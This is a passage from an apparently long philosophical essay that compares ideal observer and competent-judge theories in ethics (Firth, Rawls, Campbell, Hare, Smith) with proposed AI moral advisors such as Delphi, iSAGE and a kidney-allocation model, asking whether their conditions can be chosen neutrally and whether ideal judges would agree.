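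The simplest way to correct for bias is to hide features such as race from the participants and the program. But a postcode can still reveal race or wealth. The researchers would therefore compare how often the model gives the kidney to black and white patients who are otherwise alike, and adjust the model if the rates differ. To do this, they need the data on race that they hid from the participants.

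Whether a feature counts as a bias here depends largely on whether most participants call it one. If most people in a society thought that religion should affect who gets a kidney, the surveys would show religion as relevant and the method would not remove its influence. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg recognize that another sample might give different answers, and add that one might exclude such features on other grounds, but those grounds would have to come from outside the surveys.

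This design comes closest of all these to using a judge as evidence of moral truth. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat an ideal observer's disapproval only as evidence that an act is wrong, not as what makes it wrong, and they allow that ideal observers may sometimes be mistaken. They also want to help people apply their own standards without imposing external ones, but this aim coincides with finding moral truth only if people's standards are roughly right to begin with. If the program has learned from the surgeon's own past choices and its answer matches what he decides at three in the morning, he has good reason to think that tiredness has not misled him, but much less reason to think that his values are sound, since the program learned them from him.

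### Delphi and the missing competent judges

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million human judgments of everyday situations. Delphi outputs "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child" and "it's wrong" for "killing a bear to please a child". Its answers matched human judgments on 92.8 per cent of examples outside its training data.

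Jiang and colleagues ground Delphi in Rawls's 1951 paper. They describe his procedure as presenting many moral scenarios to various people and looking for patterns in their answers, and they say he never carried it out because the technology of his time made it unrealistic. Their account leaves out that Rawls, before looking for patterns, selected competent judges and kept only the judgments they made in good conditions.

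The people who supplied Delphi's judgments were mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States, paid by researchers to do small tasks online. Jiang and colleagues mention in one sentence that some critics doubt the competence of the judges in studies of this kind. They reply that such studies have shown the approach can reliably describe patterns of human moral judgment. The critics could accept this, because a description of people's moral judgments can be reliable even if those people are incompetent judges.

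The judgments themselves would also fail most of Rawls's conditions. A crowdworker who rates a phrase like "helping a friend spread fake news" has no facts to look into, no parties to hear and often no competing interests to weigh. The ratings probably satisfy Rawls's requirement that judgments be intuitive, but he did not adopt that requirement for reliability. He also wanted the procedure to produce a few principles in ordinary language that competent people could discuss and accept, whereas Delphi is a network built on a model with 11 billion parameters.

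Jiang and colleagues warn that the crowdworkers' shared prejudices carry over to Delphi, and they do not claim that the judgments are correct. They recommend adding general principles as constraints, as Rawls did in his later work on reflective equilibrium. But in 1951 Rawls already excluded unreliable judgments and allowed principles to overrule some of the rest. Restoring these steps might remove some of Delphi's prejudices, but not all of them if thoughtful people can share a prejudice, as Alican's example of Athens suggests.

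### Extrapolated wishes and the view from everywhere

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, compares a version for one person with theories on which a person's good is whatever a fully informed version of herself would advise.

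Critics of ideal advisor theories argue that no single mind could take in all the lives a person might lead. Firth's omnipercipient observer faces the same problem. Muehlhauser and Williamson think that extrapolating a person's values may escape such objections, because it is used to find out what is good for someone, not to define it. They suggest replacing the single advisor with something like a parliament of differently informed versions of the person.

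Researchers can check small extrapolations from what people judge now to what they would judge if they knew more. In 1972 the American judge Thurgood Marshall wrote that his fellow citizens would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers can test this by giving people information about executions and asking them again. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, who took the idea of correcting for ignorance from Marshall, cite a 1976 study by Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar as confirming his prediction. A mistake in a larger extrapolation would be hard to detect, because nobody can interview a person who knows vastly more than any human being.

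In the draft paper *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) asks whether language models might offer a "view from everywhere". Rawls's original position makes people impartial by hiding their class, race and sex from them. But a wealthy person who imagines not knowing she is wealthy still has a lifetime of experience as a wealthy person. A language model has no class or race of its own, and it has learned from the writing of people in many positions. Neuman suggests that it might become impartial by combining many identities instead of setting one aside.

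Neuman does not claim that such a model would know moral truths, and gives several reasons its answers might only look impartial. The model might be averaging the opinions in its training text, or repeating the outlook of the educated English speakers who wrote much of it. Its developers might also have rewarded it for using the language of fairness and inclusion. To distinguish between these explanations, Neuman proposes comparing a model's answers when it is told that it is rich, that it is poor, or that it does not know which it will be. Researchers could also invent groups, such as the "Orins" and the "Belans", so that the model cannot rely on familiar political associations. If its decisions changed only when familiar labels replaced the invented ones, it would be responding to the labels rather than to who was worse off.

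A model that passed these tests would meet a condition much like disinterestedness, but it might still apply a mistaken standard impartially. The tests also cannot show that a model understands what poverty is like, and Neuman grants that a model lacks the direct experience of hunger or humiliation that Rawls would have counted in a judge's favour.

| Condition | Artificial moral advisor | iSAGE | Kidney method | Delphi | View from everywhere |
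|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts that matter by the user's values | The user's records and outside sources | Patients' features, with a correction for missing information | General language training and short descriptions of situations | Very broad training text |
| Imagination of others' interests | Not required, but can include a partner's values | Not required | Left to the participants | Left to the crowdworkers | Descriptions of many lives, experience of none |
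| Impartiality | Yes, unless the user decides otherwise | Follows the user's attachments | Removes influences that participants call biases | Reproduces shared prejudices | Hoped for, from combining identities |
| Emotion | None, but may recommend emotions | May use the user's feelings as evidence | Tries to remove distortion by strong emotion | No condition | No condition |
| Consistency | Same input, same advice | Tracks changing values and points out conflicts with conduct | Corrects for order and wording | No separate condition | Same verdict when only identities change |
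| Whose values | The user's, within filters | The user's, as her records suggest | The participants', singly or combined | Mainly educated, white US crowdworkers' | Those in the training text and the developers' later training |
| Is a truth beyond these values the target? | No, though its designers hope users will move towards one | No | Partly, since corrected judgments count as evidence | No | No |

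Imagination is the condition that the designers have done least to meet. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg consider the objection that software cannot know what it is like to be a kidney patient fighting to stay alive. They reply that designers can build human concerns into the software by training it on people's judgments. This works only as well as those people imagine the patient's situation. A participant who compares two lists of patients' features may never think about what years of dialysis are like, and none of the three corrections is meant to detect this.

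### Do people have values to enter?

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object that there is no moment when a person could enter her true values into the advisor. Psychologists have found that people judge a harm differently depending on whether it came from an action or an omission, whether it involved physical contact, and how the case is described. Values can also change suddenly, for example when someone watches the video of George Floyd's murder. Giubilini and Savulescu treat much of this variation as error for the advisor to correct, but Liu and colleagues think people need the variation to respond to new situations.

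Some writers thought in 2022 that a program able to follow each person's changing priorities might as well count as artificial general intelligence. The iSAGE proposal partly answers them, since a language model could follow these changes through a person's records. But this answer weakens the comparison with an ideal observer, because an advisor that adapts to every change in the user's values can correct her factual mistakes and lapses of memory but has no basis for treating any of those changes as a mistake.

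Liu and colleagues also doubt that people would use the advice well. In studies they cite, people were more willing to act on an AI system's judgment when it fitted their existing moral and political views. A program that learned from which advice its user accepted would therefore give her advice that increasingly matched what she already believed. Other research suggests that people may be too trusting. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites studies in which people considered AI systems more trustworthy than human advisors, and in which AI systems subtly influenced people's moral judgments. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that surprising advice will make people reflect, but people can dismiss unwelcome advice or adopt it without reflecting.

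A more philosophical objection is that people need to know what good moral advice is to recognize it, and someone who knows that hardly needs an advisor. Liu and colleagues connect this objection with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who cannot decide whether to go to war or stay with his mother. If he consults a priest whose leanings he knows, he has in a sense already chosen the answer.

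The first part of this objection seems too strong. The woman with the cup can recognize useful advice about bins without already knowing which bin to use. Firth and Rawls described judges by their traits so that people could choose one without first knowing the right verdict. Sartre's point is more damaging to the artificial moral advisor, because a user who picks the Catholic or utilitarian version picks it for its leanings.

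Liu and colleagues are more hopeful, though still cautious, about an advisor for doctors, who already share a framework of four principles (autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice) and can consult trained clinical ethicists. Giubilini and Savulescu had used IBM's Watson, which recommended diagnoses and treatments, to illustrate how their advisor might work. Watson later recommended unsafe cancer treatments, and IBM shelved the project in 2020, according to Liu and colleagues.

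### Deferring to a good judge

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue in *Rage against the authority machines* that AI moral advisors should be "inspiration machines", which help people think, and not "authority machines", which issue verdicts. Their objection to authority machines would apply even if the advice were always right. In their example, Rahij can let Sonja know that it is raining by telling her or by pointing at the window. If he tells her, she *defers* to him, and her knowledge depends on his reliability. If he points, he *inspires* her to find out for herself.

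They give several reasons. Someone who learns from an authority that an act is wrong may not understand why, and so will not know what to do in a new case. She also leaves moral thinking to others, although a community needs its members to question its authorities. And she gets no practice in judging, so if the software stops working, she will judge no better than before, and perhaps worse. Landes and colleagues think that Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor encourages deference because it starts from the user's own values, and once she has entered them, she may feel that her moral work is done.

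The force of this objection depends on what the advice is for. Landes and colleagues count an advisor as a success if it improves people's motives and understanding, and Giubilini and Savulescu also present theirs as a form of moral enhancement. But the patients waiting for a kidney have a greater stake in a fair decision than in the surgeon's moral growth, and the surgeon has only minutes to decide. The siblings want someone else to judge because they do not trust their own thinking about the house. If a judge is more reliable than they are, they can reasonably defer to her, so the objection gives them no reason to stop looking for one.

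Landes and colleagues favour the "Socratic assistant" that Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* describes this assistant as having no built-in ethical view. It asks the user questions, gives her information and points out faults in her arguments. Giubilini and colleagues suspect that the assistant's emphasis on logical rigour may favour some theories of morality and leave too little room for emotion.

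A Socratic assistant hardly needs to resemble an ideal observer. Landes and colleagues imagine a biologist who checks her statistics after a colleague jokes that they are wrong, and finds a real mistake. The joke was useful even though the colleague had no idea whether it was true. A Socratic assistant could likewise help people who took its questions seriously, whether or not it was a reliable judge. It would still need some impartiality, because its choice of questions can push people towards an answer. Landes and colleagues point out that "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can be a verdict in the form of a question.

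### Values that do not form a system

Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, argues that truths about values may not fit together and support each other as truths in many other subjects do. Someone who knows when a queen was born and how old she was at her coronation can work out the year of the coronation and reject a false date. A language model can use such connections to fill gaps and catch errors. To the extent that truths about values lack these connections, Queloz argues, we can rely less on language models to deliberate for us. The daughter's six years of nursing and the son's three children may both be good reasons for a larger share, but someone who knows all about both may still be unable to tell how much each counts against the other.

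If Queloz is right, consistency is less reassuring than it seems, because a program that always produces a neat ranking may obscure a real conflict. Human judges face the same conflicts. Queloz concludes that where values do not form a system, the person who has to act must play a larger part in the decision. This is plausible for Alex, who is partly deciding what sort of daughter to be, but less so for the surgeon, whose wish to be a certain sort of doctor is no reason to give a kidney to one patient rather than another.

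Muriel Leuenberger concluded that the personal nature of deliberation counts against personalized advisors and in favour of general ones. Queloz develops her argument in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025) but thinks that general advisors have fundamental limits too. Alex's case suggests why both kinds are limited. When she asks what to do, a personalized advisor's prediction of what someone with her record would do does not answer her question. A general advisor can explain what is at stake for her and her parents, but it cannot tell her how to weigh a career against a family if no general truth settles that.

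Queloz also objects on political grounds, in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), that personalized advisors may treat injustices in society as problems of personal aspiration, and so help to keep those injustices in place. Lang (2025) replies to Queloz in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* that the central worry is that those with more power will manipulate users. Liu and colleagues similarly feared that companies competing to sell moral advice would exploit users as social media companies do.

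Rawls would not accept a judge who stood to gain from her verdict. A program has no use for a share of the house, but the company that trains it may profit if advice that favours the daughter keeps her as a customer. The siblings can find out whether the family friend rents her flat from the daughter, but they have no comparable way to check what a company gains from its program's advice. Queloz proposes, among other constraints, that the public should be able to contest the norms that AI moral advisors apply.

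## Whether the conditions can be chosen without assuming moral answers

Queloz would let the public contest the norms that an AI moral advisor applies. Impartiality could be one such norm, which people can also contest in a human judge. A father may believe that he owes his own child more than he owes a stranger's, simply because she is his. If we send his case to a judge who must care equally about both children, he can complain that we decided against him when we chose the judge.

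Critics make the same complaint about ideal observers. The rule against circularity forbids describing a judge by her verdicts, but a list of her traits can still include moral ideals. Being impartial and sympathizing equally with everyone look like ways of being good, whereas knowing the price of a roof does not. Jonathan Harrison, whom Campbell quotes, asked in 1971 why anyone should think that an ideal observer is dispassionate or consistent, unless we already approve of these traits. He suspected philosophers of "rigging the election" by redefining the observer until he approves of what they approve of.

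*Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* briefly replies that some philosophers deny that impartiality is morally desirable, which is evidence that it is not an obvious moral ideal. But their disagreement does not make it neutral to assume impartiality. If anything, it strengthens the father's complaint, since a list that includes impartiality takes a side in a live dispute.

### When a moral assumption does harm

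Campbell answers Harrison with a distinction from Bruce Brower between two senses in which we might settle what is valuable before we describe the observer. In the first, facts about value are entirely separate from facts about how anyone would respond, which would refute any constitutive theory. In the second, we have beliefs about what is valuable and let them guide us in building the theory. Campbell thinks the second is harmless and unavoidable. An observer who cared only about the number of blades of grass in Mongolia would be useless, because morality is not about grass. But Campbell would also object to an observer who had exactly the reactions we already endorse.

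This is a point about how someone may build a theory, but the siblings want to know whether they can learn anything from the family friend who judges between them. That depends on what they ask her. The daughter appeals to care and the son to need, which are reasons anyone could have. Requiring the friend to be impartial assumes only that being a particular person is not a reason for a larger share, and neither sibling was relying on such a reason. She can therefore still decide either way, and her decision may surprise them both.

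The father thinks a parent's tie to a child counts in its own right. A judge who must care equally about all children cannot agree. She might recommend that parents favour their own children because children do better that way, but that is not his reason. Firth's condition leaves the question open. It excludes only interests in particular persons as such, so Firth's observer may approve of parents in general favouring their children. The list of conditions can therefore safely include a moral assumption that the people consulting the judge share, but not one they are arguing about.

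### A benevolent observer

Campbell's own theory is a good test because he openly changes what the observer cares about. Firth left out compassion because he thought a judge needs only the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with it. Campbell's observer knows all the relevant facts, is rational, and is *benevolent*, meaning it cares impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures for its own sake. Its mind is otherwise as simple as these traits allow, so it lacks the ordinary human responses Firth relied on. Campbell says he stipulates impartiality because he thinks it defines what morality is about.

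Nadia broke her promise to her brother to save a stranger's dog, and the first five of Firth's traits do not settle whether she acted wrongly. A benevolent observer considers everyone's welfare, including the dog's, since dogs are conscious. The promise matters only through its effects, such as the brother's worry and his trust in her afterwards. If the dog would otherwise have died, the observer will almost certainly prefer that she saved it. (Campbell would give up words like "wrong" and speak only of better and worse.) Replacing "otherwise normal" with benevolence on the list therefore rules out the view that a promise has some weight of its own.

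For this observer, only welfare has *essential value*, Campbell's term for the value that something has in every possible world. A benevolent observer by definition cares about welfare for its own sake, so a benevolent observer in any possible world cares about it. The observer cares about nothing else in this way, so freedom, knowledge and justice matter only as far as they serve welfare.

Campbell acknowledges that the observer doesn't prove this, and he argues for it separately. He asks us to imagine a switch that would greatly improve everyone's welfare without changing their freedom. Surely there is some moral pressure to flip it. If the switch would instead give everyone more freedom without changing their welfare, Campbell feels no pressure to flip it. Someone who values freedom for its own sake does, and Campbell admits that he can't say anything to change that person's mind. He then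 makes the observer's care match his own answer, and concedes that the resulting explanation "makes no argumentative progress" over the plain claim that only welfare matters.

Benevolence also settles a question about population, with an answer that few people would set out to get. Suppose that 10 billion people have 100 units of welfare each, for a total of 1,000 billion. In another world, 2,000 billion people have one unit each, just enough to make their lives worth living, for a total of 2,000 billion. If more total welfare is always better, the second world is better. Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion, and many philosophers reject theories that imply it.

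Campbell accepts that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, happier one. He argues that a world improves if we add people who are almost as happy as those already there, even if the average falls very slightly. Repeating this step often enough leads to the vast population, which is better than the original provided that a series of improvements always ends in a better world than it began with. He also cites Michael Huemer's reasons for distrusting our reaction to this conclusion, which are that we tend to ask which world we would rather live in and that we cannot really imagine the difference between one huge number and another.

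Christian Coons's "ideal carer" cares about individuals and wants their welfare for their sake, while Campbell's observer cares about welfare itself. According to Campbell, this difference alone reverses the verdict on the larger population. Moving to it would either make the people who exist worse off in order to create others or replace them, and nobody wants a person to cease to exist out of care for her. Campbell objects that the ideal carer would also be indifferent to adding a hundred million happy people to a world of one million, even if the newcomers lived in complete isolation and did the others no harm. He finds this indifference absurd and keeps his own observer.

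Here Campbell chooses between two judges partly by looking at their verdicts. That may be a reasonable way to build a theory, but someone who does not know whether extra happy people make a world better cannot find out by consulting either judge. She would have to answer that question before she knew which judge to consult.

### Hare's archangel

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, hoped to reach similar verdicts without putting any moral ideal into the description of the judge. Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, begins with a small dilemma. He has promised his children a picnic on the river, and then a lifelong friend arrives from Australia for one afternoon and wants to see the Oxford colleges. His upbringing has taught him to keep promises and also not to disappoint friends. To settle the conflict by consulting the same upbringing again would be "viciously circular", he thinks, because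 the upbringing is what is in question. He therefore wants a method that relies on facts and logic, and on no intuitions except those about what words mean. It has four steps:

1. To say that someone ought to do something is to prescribe it, not just to describe it.
2. Whoever makes a moral judgment about one situation must make the same judgment about every exactly similar situation, including imaginary ones.
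3. In some of those situations, the person judging is in the position of the child who misses the picnic, or of the disappointed friend.
4. So he can accept only a judgment that does the best, all in all, for everyone involved.

These are the judgments of an act-utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. Hare calls a being an *archangel* if it has superhuman knowledge and no human weakness, and so could do all its moral thinking in this way. Human beings are often in a hurry and tend to "cook" their reasoning in their own favour, so they also need simple principles that they feel bad about breaking. If Nadia was well brought up, she should feel some guilt about her brother even if an archangel would have told her to look for the dog.

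If the argument worked, it would fully answer the charge of circularity, because anyone who used the word "ought" would already have accepted the archangel's standard. But the fourth step is doubtful. Imagining myself in everyone's position does not tell me how to combine what I find there. Hare combines it as one person might combine the gains and losses in his own life. According to Ben-Moshe, Smith's impartial spectator instead compares people's interests in the context of their own perspectives, without fusing them into one person. Like the archangel, the spectator is impartial and imagines himself in everyone's place, yet he could refuse to let many small gains outweigh one person's ruin.

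A person could also follow the whole argument and still not care to think like an archangel. Hare's son John, also a philosopher, makes the related point that wanting to approximate the archangel's thinking is itself an ideal, and that we need more than the archangel's method to decide which ideals to live by (summarized in Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3.3, "Ideals"*). Knight makes the broader claim that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so some appeal to human judgment is unavoidable.

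### Checking a telescope

Perhaps we can trust a moral judge without a neutral justification if we can check the results, just as people trusted telescopes before anyone had a good theory of optics. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his critics could ask whether the telescope had produced them. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, says that the proper response was to point the telescope at something whose size, shape and distance people already knew. Cummins argues that this kind of check, called *calibration*, is impossible for philosophical intuitions, the judgments about cases that philosophers use as evidence.

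Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, sets out Cummins's requirements for the answers used to check an instrument. Suppose the siblings want to calibrate the family friend. The answers must concern justice, so her record at predicting the weather is irrelevant. They cannot come from her or from anyone else whose moral judgment needs checking, such as a second wise friend. They also cannot concern cases on which everyone already agrees, because Cummins sees no point in such a test. That leaves a complete moral theory with independent support, and if the siblings had one, they would not need the friend. Cummins concludes that intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

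Irikefe objects that eyesight would fail the same test. An optician checks your eyes with her own, and anyone who checked hers used eyes too. Brian Weatherson had pointed out that we can check sight against touch, whereas intuition does not divide into separate senses. Irikefe rightly answers that touch would need checking too, but two senses that work in different ways are unlikely to make the same mistake, so their agreement is evidence that both are reliable. Agreement between two moral judges with the same upbringing is weaker evidence, because they could easily make the same mistake.

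A better reply is that Cummins asks for too much. Irikefe cites Edouard Machery's observation that people checked Galileo's telescope against towers and other objects on earth, not against lunar craters, and that an opponent, Martin Horky, exploited the difference. In *Intuition & Calibration* (2012), Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues turn this kind of extrapolation into a method, in which we check an instrument on part of its range and then use a theory of how it works to argue that it is reliable on the rest. They do not think anyone can yet do this for philosophical intuitions.

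Irikefe thinks the conditions can be chosen without assuming moral answers. He would start from everyday judgments, such as that some action was kind or cruel. People use the same abilities to judge a philosopher's example, so those abilities should be reliable there too, at least if the example describes something that could easily happen, such as a quarrel over a house. This excludes examples in which people split in two or travel by teleporter. He would then use experiments to settle whether people judge a particular kind of case reliably.

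Someone who doubted the telescope could check it by walking up to the tower. We are sure that it is cruel to torment a child, but we have never checked that belief in a comparable way. Most people will readily assume that they judge such everyday cases correctly, but that is still a moral assumption, though a modest one. Being right about easy cases is also less reason to trust a judge on hard ones than Irikefe suggests. The house is a hard case because care and need support different answers, and a judge could be right that both matter but still give them the wrong weights.

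### Judges who fail the easy cases

Cummins underrates easy cases in one respect, since a judge can fail them. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), consider someone who holds, as a considered judgment, that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. He may be calm, confident and well informed, and have nothing to gain. The conditions in Rawls's later work do not exclude him, and if he adjusts his other beliefs to this one, he may reach reflective equilibrium. According to *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007), none of Rawls's conditions on initial judgments rules out a judgment because of its source, so learning this one from a cult would not disqualify it.

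Kelly and McGrath conclude that a person should start from judgments she is justified in making. Knight doubts this requirement, although he grants that it may seem like common sense. The requirement would certainly exclude the random killer. But to apply it, we have to know what justifies a moral judgment, and the conditions on considered judgments were supposed to help us work that out.

Rawls's 1951 list handles the case better. His judge has to appraise the victim's interest in staying alive as carefully as if it were her own, which would probably stop most people from approving of random killing. But this is a requirement of sympathy, one of the conditions that critics suspect of being moral ideals. Rawls also counts a judgment only if other competent judges agree with it. That excludes the random killer's judgment as long as he is unusual, but not if he lives among people who think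 as he does.

Rawls forbids us to *define* competent judges by their verdicts, but we could choose people for other reasons and then drop those who get a few obvious cases wrong. Their verdicts on those cases would no longer support any principle, since we would have dropped anyone who disagreed. But we need judges for the hard cases, and there their verdicts could still surprise us.

### Traits that help every inquiry

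Rawls can tell the father that he picked his traits because they aid inquiry of every kind, not because he admires them. A geologist also needs intelligence, knowledge and an open mind, and requiring these of her doesn't assume any moral view. This defends much of his list well, including the requirements that the judge investigate the facts carefully, hear both sides and allow for her own leanings. It also defends the ban on personal gain, to the extent that a stake in the outcome makes people careless with evidence, as it might a geologist who owns shares in the mine she is surveying.

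Rawls's defence works for the traits that the father had no reason to dispute, but it doesn't cover the one he was complaining about, the requirement to appraise every interest as if it were one's own. A geologist can study rocks well without caring about anybody. An egoist could have every trait that geology requires and still award himself the house, and someone who believed in random killing could have those traits too. Both lack sympathy and equal attention to each side.

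Alican finds it suspicious that, in essay after essay, a procedure Rawls designed justifies Rawls's own liberal outlook. He rejects the reply that a good procedure naturally favours the right answer, because whether the answer is right is what is in question. He also argues that the procedure may justify little beyond what people already widely accept, partly because Rawls counts only judgments on which competent judges agree. This second criticism weakens the suspicion that Rawls rigged the procedure. If Rawls had wanted to guarantee liberal principles, he would have been unlikely to include a condition that throws out every judgment on which competent liberals and conservatives disagree.

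### Conditions that grow out of criticism

Ben-Moshe accepts that his theory starts from impartiality, and he does not claim that impartiality is neutral. He argues that people already commit themselves to it when they judge one another. Following Smith, he thinks people want to deserve praise as well as receive it. In his example, a mother praises a child for a drawing that his brother made. The child may enjoy this at first, but will probably find it unsatisfying later, because she has the facts wrong. In time, even praise for his own drawings may not be quite enough, because his mother has a stake in praising him, so he looks for a judge who has none. The child has then arrived at two of the usual conditions, knowledge and impartiality, without consulting a list of moral ideals.

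Ben-Moshe also uses this story to answer Enoch, who asked what reason a constitutive theorist could have for idealizing the judge. People's approval already provides the first assessment of how someone behaved, and they correct it when they notice ignorance or a personal stake. Ben-Moshe therefore thinks it reasonable to suppose that corrected approval still makes conduct right. He grants that he has not ruled out the tracking reading, on which corrected approval is only evidence that the conduct was already right.

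Ben-Moshe assumes less at the start than Campbell does. Even slaveholders, he says, think that a dispute between two slaveholders calls for an impartial answer. He expects better information and wider sympathy to extend this impartiality to more people, as they may have done for John Newton, so he does not assume that it covers everyone from the beginning. This is a plausible account of how people come to criticize their own society. But a slaveholder who begins to feel sympathy for a slave might regard the feeling as a weakness and try to get over it. Ben-Moshe has to count the feeling as a correction, because the universal spectator represents any person and so cannot leave anyone out. But the slaveholder disputes that he should adopt that spectator's view.

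The slaveholder may also ask what justifies the standard itself. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord suggests checking whether our moral standards survive our own scrutiny. Ben-Moshe sees a dilemma in this test. If we ask whether the impartial spectator would approve of his own reactions, the answer must be yes, because in Smith's theory approving of a reaction means finding that one shares it. If we ask a second spectator, we need to explain why that one was not the standard in the first place.

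Ben-Moshe's solution is to let ordinary people decide whether to approve of the spectator. They should ask whether they can recognize him as the best version of themselves, someone they could come close to being if they learned more and used their sympathy and imagination. He thinks that Smith's spectator passes this test, and that Firth's observer fails it because no human could identify with him.

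Someone can then demand a justification for this test, and another for that justification, without end. Ben-Moshe gives three answers. First, the test only reassures people that the spectator is an appropriate standard, and does not make any moral judgment correct. Second, once a person identifies decisively with an ideal self, the commitment carries through all further levels, an idea he adapts from Harry Frankfurt's work on desires. Third, and most important, any higher standard would either be unintelligible to human beings or have no hold on them.

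That last answer suits a constitutive theory, which ties morality to human psychology. It has little force on the tracking reading, because the limits of what can move us are no evidence about facts that are independent of us. Even a constitutive theorist should worry that the recognition test is too easy to pass. A slaveholder might see the best version of himself in an honourable master who deals fairly with other masters. Ben-Moshe says the slaveholder could still reason his way to the universal spectator from his desire to be worthy of approval, even if he chose not to. But Ben-Moshe admits he has not conclusively shown that most people have this desire. And a slaveholder who has it may care only about deserving the approval of other slaveholders.

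## Whether qualified judges would agree and whether we could know their verdicts

Suppose that John Newton and the slaveholder each imagine the best version of himself as a spectator, and the two spectators disagree about slavery. Ben-Moshe can reply that the slaveholder's spectator needs wider sympathy. The disagreement is harder for Firth to answer, because on his theory an act is right only if *any* ideal observer would react to it favourably. A single possible observer who met every condition and reacted differently would make it false that the act is right.

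This dissenting observer does not have to exist. The blog post *ideal disagreement* (2010) argues that disagreement between ideal judges matters just as much when it is merely possible, unlike disagreement between thermometers. If your thermometer and mine show different temperatures, I learn that at least one of them is wrong, but I learn nothing by imagining a thermometer that disagrees with mine. The post's claim about ideal judges is certainly true on Firth's theory, because that theory is dispositional.

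If ideal observers would disagree about the mother's house, as they might about Nadia's promise, Firth could accept that no division is either fair or unfair. The defence of Firth in *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* would still hold, because the siblings would still contradict each other, though both would be wrong. Alternatively, he could say that a division is fair for the daughter if observers with her temperament would approve of it, but that would make his theory relativist.

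### Normal people with different fears

Apart from the five demanding traits, Firth makes observers alike only by requiring that they be otherwise normal, but normal people differ in temperament, experience and appetite for risk. *Teoria idealnego obserwatora a problem relatywizmu* (Jaśtal 2007), a Polish study of whether the theory can avoid relativism, takes a harder example, the fear of death and suffering, from the philosopher Włodzimierz Galewicz. Suppose a family must decide whether a man who can no longer speak for himself should have a painful treatment that might give him another year. Two observers know the odds and imagine the pain and the extra year equally vividly, but they react differently because one dreads death more and the other dreads pain more. An observer with neither fear would not be a normal human being. Anyone who stipulated the right amount of each fear would be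 making the moral decision that he wanted the observer to make.

According to Jaśtal, Firth assumes that observers with the same knowledge, imagination and impartiality will also have the same morally important reactions. Brandt thought that studies of other cultures counted against this, since people in different societies seem to condemn different things even when they agree on the facts and have nothing at stake. Firth replied that no such study could rule out ignorance, self-interest and failure to understand others as explanations for the differences. Jaśtal concludes that neither man can settle the matter with evidence, because we can only guess at an ideal observer's reactions by extrapolating from our own.

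This stalemate is a bigger problem for Firth than for Brandt. Brandt only has to doubt that all ideal observers would agree, whereas Firth needs them to agree about an act before he can call it right or wrong. If nobody can tell whether they would agree about the painful treatment, nobody can tell on Firth's theory whether giving it is right.

Campbell tries to prevent disagreement by describing a benevolent observer that lacks ordinary human responses and so has no temperament that could vary. He suspects that there could be only one such observer, since he cannot see what would make two of them react differently, but he calls this a hunch and suspends judgment until there is a better theory of minds. Two observers might still differ if both cared impartially about everyone's welfare but one cared more about helping the worst off. Campbell could exclude one of them by defining benevolence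 more exactly, but he would then have to decide in the definition how much extra help the worst off deserve.

### Carson's partial agreement

Thomas Carson set out to refute the relativism of his students at Virginia Polytechnic but ended up conceding part of it. He writes in the preface to *The Status of Morality* (1984) that he came to his views "kicking and screaming". He had hoped to defend a stronger objectivism but concluded that nobody could do so without begging the question against people who reject it.

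Carson's version of the theory allows ideal observers to disagree. In a passage that Ben-Moshe quotes, he reasons that if all ideal observers would share an attitude on only some moral issues, then only those issues have objectively correct answers. He describes the result as either "a minimal objectivism" or a moderate relativism. Perhaps every ideal observer would condemn torturing a child for fun, while some would side with Nadia about her promise and others with her brother.

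Ben-Moshe finds a similar position in Smith, who thought that some virtues properly vary between societies. Smith remarks that politeness Russians would greatly admire would seem barbarous at the French court, and that a Polish nobleman would look miserly if he were as careful with money as people in Amsterdam expect a citizen to be. In Ben-Moshe's account, each society's own spectator settles such matters, but a universal spectator overrules all of them on slavery and genocide.

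Carson's position is easier to defend than Firth's, because a few disagreements among ideal observers do not refute it. But the siblings want a judge because the house is a hard case, and ideal observers seem most likely to disagree about hard cases. If they disagree about this one, the siblings' question has no correct answer.

Taliaferro defended the theory against Carson in *The Environmental Ethics of the Ideal Observer* (1988) and, in the same year, in a paper on whether to relativize it. In his later encyclopedia entry, *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, he replies that there is no reason to suppose that ideal observers would disagree. One can support this by noting that real disputes often depend on facts that one side does not know or interests that one side has not imagined, and that many would probably end if those differences disappeared. But the example of the man facing painful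 treatment gives at least some reason to expect that a few would remain. Even if there were no such reason, Firth would still need grounds for expecting agreement.

On the tracking reading, there could still be a fair way to divide the house even if ideal observers disagreed, but some of them would fail to detect it. Full information, vivid imagination and impartiality would then not guarantee a correct moral judgment.

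### Eleven judges and a vote

Rawls needs much less agreement than Firth, because he only requires real competent judges to mostly agree about the cases he starts from. He defends his stability condition by saying that it is unreasonable to be confident in a judgment when competent people dispute it. Campbell is inclined to disagree. He imagines two people who solve an equation, check their work repeatedly by several methods and still get different answers, and he thinks neither has to become less confident. But at most one of the answers is right, so neither person should put her chance of being right above a half unless she has some reason to think she is the better mathematician.

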